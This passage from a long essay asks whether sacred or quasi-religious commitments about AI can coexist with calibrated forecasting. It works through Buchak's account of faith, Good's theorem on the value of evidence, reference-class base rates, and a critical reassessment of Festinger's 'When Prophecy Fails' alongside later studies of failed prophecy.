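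On this account, faith goes beyond the evidence without changing anyone's probabilities. Buchak rejects three other accounts on which it would change them. If faith meant believing more strongly than the evidence warrants, a person would have to think something like "this is 60% likely, but I am 90% sure of it", and it is hard to imagine anyone keeping that up. If it meant acting as though the claim were certain, the faithful would have to lie when asked how confident they were, and accept a bet that risked a million dollars to win a penny. If it meant assuming the claim from the start and reading all later evidence in its light, acting on faith would not feel risky, though it does. Buchak adds an objection from the philosopher Robert Adams, who wrote that religious ethics commonly asks people to be "humble, teachable, open to correction", even about their most important beliefs. She put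 her own view more bluntly in a reply to a critic, writing that people shouldn't "manufacture high credences" when the evidence doesn't yield them (*Lara Buchak replies*, Why Evolution Is True, 2013).

Buchak's account also implies that nobody can have faith in something they are certain of. A friend may say she has faith that a student passed his exam, but she stops saying it once he shows her the grade. This conflicts with the common religious expectation that faithful people will be certain. If Buchak is right, a community that treats a credence of 0.3 as disloyal has misunderstood faith, because a member who commits herself at 0.3 takes a much bigger risk than one who does so at 0.99.

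Whether taking the risk is sensible is a separate question. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and steadfastness in the face of counter-evidence*, gives the example of Mary, who wants Andy, a colleague she has known for years, as her business partner. Andy is under investigation for fraud. Partnership with him is worth 9 to her if he is innocent and −1 if he is guilty, while a safe partner, Bob, is worth 7 either way. Mary is 90% sure that Andy is innocent. She has so much other evidence about him that a guilty verdict would lower this only to about 83%, but that drop would be enough to make her choose Bob. If she waits for the investigation's verdict before choosing, a mistaken one could lead her to turn down a good partnership.

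Buchak calculates that Mary does slightly better by choosing Andy at once (7.1) than by waiting for the report (7.05), even though there is no penalty for waiting. But this result requires a particular kind of risk aversion, in which Mary gives the worst outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. On the standard theory, which weights each outcome by its probability, Andy would still be worth about 7.3 after a guilty verdict, so Mary would choose him whatever the verdict and lose nothing by reading the report. Buchak acknowledges that her alternative theory of risk is controversial, which makes it a weak reason to turn down free information.

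Delay is a stronger reason, because if Andy will have found another partner by the time the report comes out, Mary has to decide using what she already knows. More generally, Buchak thinks committing without further evidence is most likely to be rational when a person already has a high credence, the evidence she might find would be inconclusive, and waiting has a serious downside. Buchak says Mary should wait if contrary evidence would lower her credence a lot.

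Faith of this kind needs evidence at the start. Buchak, in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, compares that evidence to a ladder that a believer has to climb before kicking it away. The believer can still look at evidence afterwards. A theologian, for example, can go on studying arguments about God's existence, provided that she doesn't make her way of life depend on the results. Buchak values such commitments because they let people carry out long and risky projects that they might otherwise abandon at the first bad news. She therefore defends keeping a commitment for a time even when the latest evidence, taken alone, would favour dropping it. *Uncertain Faith Comes to Harvard*, the Harvard Salient's report on one of her lectures, describes the contrary evidence that faith should withstand as inconclusive.

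Buchak's standard of rationality is also weaker than calibration. She requires a person's credences to be consistent with each other and with how that person reads the evidence. She admits that someone who believes aliens have abducted him can pass this test. A believer in the singularity could likewise pass with a credence of 0.9 that is badly wrong. Her theory implies only that faith doesn't require such a mistake.

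### Devotion at a credence of 0.3

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to devote her working life to preparing for an AI future she hopes for. If that future comes, her devotion will be worth 100 to her. If it doesn't, she will have wasted some years, which she values at −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If her credence that the future will come is *p*, devotion has an expected value of 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 10. At a credence of 0.3 that is 23, so she should devote herself even though she thinks the future probably won't come. Devotion is worthwhile at any credence above 10/110, or about 0.09.

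She therefore does not need to talk herself into a higher probability. If asked, she can say 30% and carry on working. Many people already treat long shots this way, as researchers do when they try a treatment that will probably fail but would save many lives if it worked.

Suppose she could first read a free report on the technology's progress. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone in her position can expect to do at least as well by reading it before she decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces similar results to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good's theorem holds because reading the report lets the woman make the best choice for each possible result, whereas without it she must make one choice to cover them all. She is also still free to make the choice she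 would have made anyway. Her expected value goes up unless the same choice is best for every possible result.

Suppose the report has a 90% chance of being favourable if the hoped-for future is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A favourable report would raise her credence from 0.3 to about 0.66. An unfavourable one would lower it to about 0.05, and she would then do better to abstain.

| What happens | Chance | Devote now | Read the report first |
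|---|---|---|---|
| Future comes, favourable report | 0.27 | 100 | 100 |
| Future comes, unfavourable report | 0.03 | 100 | 0 |
| Future does not come, favourable report | 0.14 | −10 | −10 |
| Future does not come, unfavourable report | 0.56 | −10 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 23 | 25.6 |

The second row shows the danger that Buchak emphasises. In 3% of cases, a misleading report makes the woman give up something that would have succeeded. But in 56% of cases the report saves her from a wasted effort, and on balance it is worth 2.6 to her. A weaker report, with an 80% chance of being favourable if the future is coming and 40% if it isn't, would be worth nothing, because even an unfavourable result would leave her credence at 0.125, which is still high enough to make devotion worthwhile.

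The calculation changes if she has to wait for the report and the delay reduces what her devotion achieves when the future does come. If the delay takes more than about 9.6 off the 100, she does better to start at once. So Good and Buchak don't contradict each other. Good's theorem covers evidence she can get without losing anything, and Buchak's best cases for faith are mostly ones in which getting evidence means giving something up. But a person who cites the harm of delay should be able to say roughly how much she would lose by waiting, and she loses almost nothing by reading a report that is already on her desk.

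Good's theorem has exceptions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel unless she first learned who the villain was. Checking up on a friend may sometimes damage the friendship in a similar way, although Buchak suspects that unjustified suspicion is usually what hurts the friend. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, imagine a bet on whether the hand of an unmarked clock points to an odd or an even minute. A quick glance narrows the answer to three neighbouring minutes, with the true one in the middle. If the hand points to 53, which is odd, the remaining options are 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. At every position, two of the three options are wrong in this way, so anyone who glances will bet the wrong way.

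The most relevant exception arises when people respond badly to evidence. Good's theorem assumes that they will respond correctly once they have it, and Ahmed and Salow mention earlier work showing that the theorem can fail when people are obstinate or think wishfully. If the woman would find an excuse to dismiss an unfavourable report, the report is worth nothing to her, and any time she spends on it is wasted. A defender of the incompatibility view can say that people with sacred commitments are the ones who would dismiss it. This objection is serious, but it concerns how believers behave, which they might learn to change.

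The size of the stakes also matters. If successful devotion were worth 1,000 instead of 100, devotion would be the woman's better choice at any credence above about 0.01, so the unfavourable report, which leaves her at 0.05, would no longer affect her decision. This is a milder form of the incompatibility view's point about infinite value. Defenders of the compatibility view can answer that most people who hold an outcome sacred still have to decide how to serve it. Someone who would give up anything for human survival has to choose between, say, slowing AI down and building better safeguards. That choice depends on which is more likely to help humanity survive, and placing infinite value on survival makes it more important to judge those probabilities correctly.

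### One kind of belief or two

Buchak gives each believer a single credence and asks what the person should do with it. Another way to keep faith and probability apart is to treat religious belief as a separate attitude from factual belief, as the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen does in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (2014). He calls this attitude "religious credence", but he doesn't mean a probability. He argues that factual beliefs guide people in every setting, shape their other thoughts, and give way to contrary evidence. Religious credences, he says, have a moral pull on the people who hold them, can be freely elaborated, and are open to influence from special authorities.

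WGBH (2014) distinguishes factual from religious belief with an imaginary man, Devon, who factually believes that humans evolved more than 100,000 years ago and religiously believes that God created them less than 10,000 years ago. Factual beliefs operate even in make-believe, so children who pretend that a lump of Play-Doh is a cookie still know not to bite it. On Van Leeuwen's theory, religious beliefs operate in fewer settings.

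If he is right, a believer in the singularity could affirm at a meeting on Sunday that it is coming, then give it a 20% chance by 2045 in a forecasting tournament on Monday, without lying either time. The forecast would express her factual belief, and her sacred belief would not affect it.

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, disputes the evidence that religious and factual belief are different attitudes. He argues that ordinary factual beliefs also lose their influence in some settings, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour well outside religious settings, so whether a belief depends on its setting is weak evidence of whether it is religious. Van Leeuwen (2017), in *Two paradigms for religious representation*, replied that Levy had misunderstood what he meant by factual belief and that Levy's theory fitted poorly with much research on the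 psychology of religion. Konrad Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, partly sides with Levy, saying that religious and factual beliefs differ in what they are about, not in the attitude people take to them.

Van Leeuwen's theory probably describes some believers and not others. A review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts people who set their doctrines aside outside religious settings with "true believers", who have a single map of the world that includes God's creation and reject whatever conflicts with it. The reviewer complains that Van Leeuwen has no systematic evidence of how common each type is. Nobody seems to have counted them among people with sacred commitments to AI either. A person's decisions away from the group, such as whether she saves for a retirement that starts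 in 2060, could give a rough idea of which type she is. They are only a hint, though, because someone who sincerely gives the singularity an 80% chance by 2045 might still save in case it doesn't happen by then.

The compatibility view doesn't depend on Van Leeuwen's account, and may be stronger without it. If a sacred belief responds to authority but not to evidence, a believer might one day use it in her forecasts without noticing. Buchak's approach is more demanding, because the believer has only one credence and has to take awkward facts into account when setting it. But it also means she gives the same answer to everyone who asks.

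### Religious teaching about the future

Religious traditions contain plenty of advice against overconfident prediction. Jesus says in Matthew's Gospel that nobody knows the day or the hour of the end, not even the angels. The Quran teaches that knowledge of the Hour belongs to God alone. In 1516 the Fifth Lateran Council of the Catholic Church forbade preachers to announce a fixed time for the coming of the Antichrist or the Last Judgement. The Letter of James rebukes merchants who talk confidently about next year's profits, since they don't know what tomorrow will bring. Deuteronomy says that if what a prophet announces in God's name does not happen, the message did not come from God.

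A Christian who applied these teachings to AI would be suspicious of anyone who claimed to know the year of the singularity or of an AI catastrophe. That should make a forecaster more careful. But a ban on dates can also protect a belief from failed predictions. The Talmud curses those who calculate the end, explaining that when the date passed and the Messiah had not come, people would say he was never coming.

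The two effects can be separated. A believer can accept Matthew's verse that no one knows the date and still assign probabilities to different dates. She could give a well-defined singularity a 10% chance by 2035, 30% by 2050 and 40% of never happening. She would not be claiming to know the day or the hour, and later events could still count against her forecast. Some believers will reject this approach because they don't understand prophecy as prediction, so they have no forecast to calibrate.

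Mitchell also thought the biblical command not to put God to the test stops a Christian from treating "God loves men" as a provisional hypothesis. For most Christians this has no bearing on AI, because checking a forecast about computers does not test God. It is more awkward for the Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, because if the singularity is the resurrection, testing a forecast of the singularity also tests a religious promise.

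The Catholic Church's most authoritative recent statement on AI is an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". A Catholic who accepts a duty to safeguard the human person still has to base her probabilities about AI on the same evidence as everyone else.

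### Why dates are harder than goals

A sacred goal, such as protecting human dignity, is the easiest commitment to combine with calibration. A person who holds one may want accurate forecasts more than other people do, because she can't protect anyone from dangers she has misjudged. She loses this advantage if she comes to treat a particular policy for reaching the goal as sacred.

Trust in an authority is harder to keep separate from calibrated belief, as Mitchell's story shows. When the partisan asks for help and doesn't get it, he says that the stranger knows best. He may be right, since a commander can have secrets to keep, but he is using his trust in the stranger to interpret the evidence about the stranger. Someone who asks an AI system whether it is trustworthy has the same problem.

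A sacred prediction with a date is the hardest case. Buchak's defence of faith works best when the contrary evidence would be inconclusive, but once the date passes, the believer has conclusive evidence without having to look for it. Suppose a group predicts a singularity by the end of 2045 and has said clearly what it means by one. By 1 January 2046, the prediction will have either come true or failed. Until then, a believer might reasonably commit herself, because waiting for certainty could mean missing her chance to help, but after that date nobody can reasonably take the prediction on faith.

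She would find the years before the deadline harder. Suppose she started at 0.3 and has worked for the cause until 2040, by which time missed signposts have lowered her credence to 0.07, just under the 0.09 at which devotion is worthwhile. Buchak's argument about long projects might justify carrying on for a while, but it wouldn't justify telling new recruits that the chance is still 30%. By then her friends and reputation may depend on the cause, and she will find it much harder to state her real credence aloud than she did at the start. The philosophers have shown that she can do so without giving up her faith, but we would have to observe believers in her position to learn whether they do.

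## The case that resemblance to religion proves nothing either way

The first two views disagree about whether people with sacred commitments can forecast well, but both focus on sacredness. The third view is that sacredness is mostly a distraction. A critic who calls an AI forecast religious may be right about the people who hold it, but that doesn't show whether the forecast will come true. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an October interview, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, says that many AI researchers have started smoking to show how sure they are that AI will cure cancer. If the story is true, those researchers have a great deal of faith in AI, but their smoking doesn't show whether AI will cure cancer.

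### The argument from resemblance

Sankar drew a different lesson. He called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult meets messianic complex". The movement tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic the month before, warning of catastrophe. Sankar said people would be right to panic if they took Coxon's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction for a scientific critique. He considers it a "theological critique", which people can weigh against what AI is actually doing.

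The argument can be made more carefully, without insults. People have often announced that a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and that those who prepare will enter paradise while the rest perish. So far they have all been wrong. Forecasts of a superintelligence that will either cure every disease or kill everyone resemble these prophecies, so they deserve the same low credence unless the forecasters can show what sets them apart. Climate scientists also predict disasters, but they work from a measured physical mechanism, and others have checked their earlier projections against the temperatures that followed. AI researchers, by contrast, have repeatedly promised human-level machines and disappointed their funders. The argument implies that people should give AI's most dramatic dangers less credence, not that AI is harmless.

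Scholars have described how predictions about AI resemble religious apocalypses. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, counts six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a tribulation, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, the rescuers are the few researchers who can make a superintelligence safe, and they correspond to the elect in religious accounts. Thelot concludes that the similarities make the warnings about AI "of less concern in the making of policy".

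### Ancestry and truth

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the belief that people will upload their minds into machines to the influence of Judaeo-Christian apocalypticism. This may explain why the idea appeals to people in the West, but whether a computer could run a human mind depends on facts about brains and computers.

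Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* compares this dispute to an older one about progress. The philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was illegitimate because it was a secular form of the Christian expectation that the world would end. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress developed because the end repeatedly failed to come, which let people see history as something they made themselves. He thought they went wrong later, when they stretched this sensible idea to answer a question left over from religion about the final purpose of history.

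Moynihan thinks the dangers of AI are real, but he suspects that the hope that a safe superintelligence would give history a perfect final state overreaches in a similar way. He also distinguishes apocalypse, which completes the moral order of the universe, from extinction, which ends it. If he is right, a prediction that AI will create a paradise resembles religion much more closely than a prediction that it will kill everyone.

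The origins of a belief do matter when people rely on testimony. Suppose a listener gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance, then raises it to 5% after hearing Coxon, because an insider ought to know. If she learns that people in Coxon's circle would have believed this whatever the evidence, she should go back to 2%. She has no reason to go lower, because she has only lost her reason for raising the estimate. The same applies to Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which presents the threat to humanity as a story imposed by the AI industry. That would be a good reason to discount the industry's word, but not to discount evidence that anyone can check independently.

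The investor Marc Andreessen makes a better objection, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out premise by premise. He holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. But the word "religious" adds nothing to this objection. A forecast that rules nothing out is bad whoever makes it. A warning that names specific signs we can check for is testable, even if it comes from a preacher. A sceptic fails the same test if he says that machines will never really think but can't say what he would accept as thinking.

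### Who gets called a cult

Critics on opposite sides use the same labels. Solnit (2026), in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, sets "worshippers of machines" against human beings. Sankar uses "cult" for people who fear that AI will kill everyone. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, shares that fear but applies the word to a company that builds AI and that he thinks is bringing an AI apocalypse closer. Moynihan found the same pattern earlier between safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

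The probabilities of catastrophe, paradise and no great change must add up to 1, so calling believers in all three religious cannot make every outcome less likely. Sankar could reply that the label fits only believers in the first two, and so makes "no great change" more likely. But some sceptics seem to hold something sacred too. Blaze Media's *The doomer delusion* (2026) recommends "spiritual sanity, not policy panic", and complains that it is fashionable to rank fakes above originals, such as chatbots above real partners.

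La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA* reports Sankar's view that secular people in Silicon Valley are filling the void left by God with AI, and that religious people are more sceptical of AI doom. The same kind of reasoning could equally explain believers' scepticism as a result of their faith. His claim that religious people are more sceptical is also doubtful, since the surveys of Chileans and religious Americans found more anxiety about AI among the more religious, although anxiety is not the same as expecting extinction.

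Other sceptics start from philosophy. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that believers and sceptics both rely on assumptions that science cannot prove, such as some sceptics' assumption that intelligence is inherently biological. The post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* rejects the usual case for AI risk because of the physicist David Deutsch's ideas about creativity and personhood. These are ordinary philosophical positions as long as their holders are willing to argue about them.

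Human uniqueness becomes a sacred value when a person finds it offensive even to compare people with machines. Each time a machine masters a task, that person may decide the task never required intelligence, so their credence that machines can be intelligent will never change. But someone can believe that only humans have souls and still think it 90% likely that machines will outperform people at every paid job.

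### How much the resemblance should change a credence

Suppose that 80% of false claims of transformation attract religious language, and that 50% of true ones do. These figures are made up, because nobody seems to have counted. They give a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, which lowers a credence of 0.2 to about 0.135. On these figures, the resemblance is weak evidence against such a claim. *Memetic Judo #1*, a post about dismissing people as doomsday prophets, similarly calls the argument from resemblance valid but weak.

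The ratio moves towards 1 if people use religious language for every large change they predict, whether or not it happens. That is plausible in the United States, where nearly 40% of people said in a 2022 poll that they were living in the end times (Abrams, 2026, *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*).

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) quotes T. A. Rickard, a historian of metals who feared in 1932 that modern weapons would destroy civilization. He compared humanity to the Gadarene swine, the possessed pigs that rush to their deaths in the Gospels. Within about a decade, bombers had set fire to London, and Dresden and Tokyo followed, but civilization survived. A reader who dismissed Rickard for sounding like a preacher would have been right to doubt that civilization would end, but would have badly underestimated the danger.

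The table starts from a credence of 0.2 each time, and all its percentages are invented.

| What the claim has in common with failed prophecies | Share of false claims with this feature | Share of true claims with it | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious language | 80% | 50% | 0.135 |
| Religious language, where people use it for any big change | 90% | 85% | 0.19 |
| Religious language, where people use it mainly for changes already under way | 40% | 60% | 0.27 |
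| Believers have moved the date twice | 40% | 10% | 0.06 |
| The only basis is a revelation | 30% | 1% | 0.008 |

The resemblance in the third row raises the credence. Those in the last two rows lower it most, because they concern how people reached the belief and what they did when it failed. A critic who has found faults like these can name them without mentioning religion.

People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Thelot's six stages tend to appear together, since a story with a prophecy and a tribulation usually has a rescue too. Someone who applied the ratio of 0.625 separately to each stage would therefore be wrong to lower her credence from 0.2 to about 0.015. The stages also fit many secular dangers, and Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. Someone who has already set a low starting credence because prophecies usually fail should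 not lower it again because the forecast sounds like a prophecy.

The resemblance also matters less to people who have examined the forecast itself. A nervous salesman is a reason to doubt a used car, but a much weaker one once a mechanic has inspected it. Religious language is most useful as a warning to people who can't assess the technical argument, which includes most of the public.

### Which past cases to count

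The starting credence usually matters more than this ratio, and it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to get a base rate. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an argument, which he calls "reference class tennis", over which class the singularity belongs in. One LessWrong contributor put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. The economist Robin Hanson put it among the changes that made growth much faster: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He extrapolated from these that the next change would bring a doubling time of one to two weeks. Yudkowsky, who expected a sudden leap by a self-improving AI, preferred a class containing the origin of life and the start of human design.

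Yudkowsky thinks none of these classes can settle the matter. Base rates work well for homework because each essay is much like the last. Students who planned to finish their essays ten days early typically finished one day early, as they said they usually did. Yudkowsky would rely on a base rate only when the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, and self-improving AI is not that similar to farming or to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

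*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a 2025 post, goes further, arguing that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply once AI models can prove a lemma or start a company in an afternoon. This may be true, but people who turn out to be wrong also say that their case is exceptional. Hanson pointed to the investors who thought the old rules did not apply to internet companies. Anyone who sets aside a base rate therefore needs a specific reason to think the causes are different this time.

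Both of the obvious classes are also selected by outcome. A list of failed apocalypses leaves out predictions that came true, and Hanson's list includes only changes that happened, such as farming, which presumably nobody predicted. A fair class would contain predictions of huge changes, whether or not the predictions came true. Even then, some cases would be hard to score. Palladium counts the fear that pollution would make the world uninhabitable as a failure, but adds that most wealthy countries required cleaner industry during the 1970s, so the warnings may have failed partly because people acted on them. The fact that no human extinction has been recorded is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record one.

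A long run of failures does not justify a credence of zero. Thelot cites a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Hanson's class gives a similar figure if its changes come at random. There were two in the last 10,000 years, which is about a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. But the gaps between his changes have shrunk from hundreds of millions of years to about ten thousand, and anyone who expects that trend to continue will give a much higher figure.

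Someone who can't decide between reference classes can take a weighted average of their success rates. Suppose a woman gives 50% of the weight to apocalyptic predictions, with a success rate of 0.5%, 30% to ambitious technology forecasts, with a rate of 10%, and 20% to forecasts that extend a measured trend, with a rate of 40%. With these invented figures, her starting credence is about 11%. Replacing the 0.5% with zero would lower it by only a quarter of a percentage point, but moving 20 points of weight from the apocalyptic predictions to the measured trends would raise it to about 19%. So she would learn more by finding out how well AI forecasts follow measured trends than by arguing about whether apocalyptic predictions never come true or almost never do.

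## What religious groups do when a prophecy fails

Apocalyptic predictions have failed often enough for researchers to study what believers do next. The popular idea that believers double down comes largely from one book about one small group, and much of the book's account of that group now looks false. If believers generally did double down, that would strongly support the incompatibility view, because they would be growing more confident in response to clear evidence that they were wrong.

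### The flood of 21 December 1954

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago suburb of Oak Park. Martin believed that extraterrestrials guided her hand as she wrote, telling her that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect the believers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The university dismissed Charles that December for promoting Martin's teachings. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

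The believers practised a password for boarding the saucer ("I left my hat at home") and removed all the metal from their clothes. No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had turned away most reporters now telephoned the newspapers themselves, and the group, which had shown little interest in recruits, became eager for them.

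Festinger explained this with a theory he called cognitive dissonance. People feel discomfort when two things they believe conflict, or when a belief conflicts with something they have done, and they reduce it by changing whatever is easiest to change. Laughead could not get his job back or make the flood arrive, but he could accept an explanation for its absence. He could also look for converts, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. (This is poor reasoning, since a convert who believes only because Laughead persuaded him adds no new evidence.)

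Festinger and his co-authors expected this only under five conditions, which Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) list in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*. Members must believe deeply, have taken steps that are hard to undo, and have the support of fellow believers. The prediction must be specific enough to fail, and it must undeniably have failed.

### What Festinger's papers contain

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with UFO magazines of the period and research notes from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The book's argument depends on the group having recruited little before the prophecy failed and vigorously afterward. The notes and magazines contradict both claims.

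The book says that apparently none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first announcement, in August 1954, published it. But a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September. Martin told an observer that her job until the cataclysm was to gather followers, and she complained that the police were watching her because of her work with high school students. Festinger and Schachter recorded a long session in which Laughead and others pressed five teenage boys to accept that they were among the 144,000 who would be saved.

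The book also treats similar events differently depending on their date. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him, and the book includes this in its account of a group that did little recruiting. An Air Force sergeant who called on 18 December got an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the new zeal. By then the saucers had once failed to arrive as predicted, but the predicted flood was still three days away.

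An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and within two years she was telling an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She went on channelling messages for decades as Sister Thedra, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which describes or defends the flood prophecy.

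Kelly's most damaging evidence concerns the researchers' own part in events. Riecken, a psychologist studying Martin, was her favourite disciple. She believed he had great spiritual importance and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he had given up nearly everything and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began writing the message about the light, which became a famous example of rationalisation in psychology.

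Other observers interfered too. One claimed to have dreamed that a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin accepted the dream as independent confirmation. The same observer faked messages from space for another member and obstructed a child welfare worker who came to check on the Laugheads' children. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* says the authors and their observers made up a third of the membership. Their influence mostly encouraged belief, which makes the group's quick collapse more telling.

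### How much of the theory survives

Kelly says that every major claim in the book is false and that its authors knew it. Some scholars think he goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFO beliefs deepened after the failure. Kelly replies that this deepening doesn't count under Festinger's own standard. Festinger held that the Millerites, an American movement that expected Christ's return in 1844, were refuted only in that expectation, not in their Christianity. By the same rule, the absence of a flood refuted Martin's prophecy but not the belief in flying saucers.

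Whether Martin "recanted" is also debatable. She said that she had never really expected a saucer, not that she had expected one and been wrong. Laughead said, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly is right to call this backtracking, but it is also a way to avoid admitting a mistake. The difference matters for calibration because people who revise their memory of what they predicted cannot learn from the prediction. Kelly admits that most of the other members' real identities are unknown. Their silence afterwards makes it likely that they lost faith in the prophecy, but it is not direct evidence of what they thought.

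The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend cognitive dissonance theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reposted article from *Psychology Today*. They point out that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments, and that Festinger never said belief would always intensify or that the effect would last. They cite a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson in which Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who thought the article was genuine later believed more strongly in his divinity. If the finding is right, these readers accepted evidence against their belief and then held it more strongly, which is the opposite of what Bayes' theorem requires. But they may have differed in other ways from the readers who doubted the article, and reading an article is much milder than waiting in the cold for a flying saucer.

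A large 2024 replication by several laboratories tested a different part of cognitive dissonance theory. Students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees, against their own views, moved towards what they had written, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a larger shift among students who have more choice about writing, but the replication did not find one. The Harmon-Joneses object that even the students with little choice felt fairly free. So cognitive dissonance may well be real, even though the story that made it famous is a bad guide to what happens when prophecies fail.

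### Shelters, Witnesses and twenty dates

Later researchers mostly did not find what Festinger reported. In a 1962 paper, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal group that expected a nuclear war. About 135 members went into fallout shelters on 4 July and stayed for 42 days. According to Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, they gathered in church within hours of coming out, and their leader asked, "Did you have victory?" They answered together, "Yes, praise the Lord!" and testified that the stay had strengthened their faith. Yet they made no greater effort to win converts, although reporters were watching and they could easily have had an audience. Kelly cites the study as evidence against both lasting conviction and recruiting, but on Melton's telling it is good evidence only against recruiting.

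Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Jehovah's Witnesses' history found, according to Kelly, that failed predictions led to less proselytizing. Singelenberg reached a similar conclusion in 1989 from a study of Dutch Witnesses and the prophecy for 1975. The Witnesses have predicted the end more than once and have always worked hard to gain converts, so if any group recruited more after a failed prophecy, they should have. The movement still survived, so a failed prophecy can hurt recruitment without ending the group.

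Balch and colleagues provide the fullest record of repeated prophetic failure. Between 1980 and 1996, they periodically observed the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, a small breakaway sect in Missoula, Montana. Its founder, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, had a revelation while in prison for molesting a patient. He announced that a nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980 and kill a third of humanity within an hour. His followers built and stocked shelters, wrote books and handed out thousands of leaflets. Balch and two students spent the night in the shelters with them.

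This group met all five of Festinger's conditions. At the first meeting after the failure, Jensen urged his followers to teach as they never had before and brought out a large box of books for them to distribute, but nobody took one. Recruiting stopped and attendance fell sharply. No one defected until six months later, and those who left usually blamed doctrinal or personal quarrels.

Jensen next predicted that Halley's comet would begin breaking up on 29 April 1986 and pelt the earth with debris. Members discussed the comet eagerly for months, but some remarked beforehand that Jensen was only a man and could be wrong. At a potluck dinner the evening before, nobody mentioned the prediction. In the 1990s Jensen's deputy, Neal Chase, set eighteen more dates, most of them for the destruction of New York by a terrorist's nuclear bomb. One of Jensen's firmest supporters began telling prospective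 members to ignore Chase's predictions. A former vice-president of the sect's council said that most members did not really believe the dates and would be shocked if one came true.

The two leaders, by contrast, sent out new press releases after each failure, some to the Vatican and the United Nations, and in 1994 Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record". Balch and colleagues conclude that Festinger's theory fits the leaders fairly well but the followers badly.

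The followers' boredom looks a lot like sound updating. Suppose a member in 1980 is 80% confident that Jensen can foresee dates, and thinks someone with that gift would be right 70% of the time and anyone else 2% of the time. She should give his first date a 56% chance of being right. After one miss, she should give the next date 39%, after two misses 21%, and after three 9%. By the twentieth date, after nineteen misses, she should give it about 2%, the same chance she would give a date from someone without the gift.

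Their behaviour is imperfect evidence of this, because Jensen had told them that Missoula would be safe from the comet, so even a convinced member had less reason to rebuild a shelter. They also kept believing in Jensen's mission, although he had written in 1979 that a religion unable to predict the exact moment of the apocalypse lacked divine guidance. By that test, each failed prediction should have lowered their confidence in the mission as well as in the dates.

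### Counting the groups that disappeared

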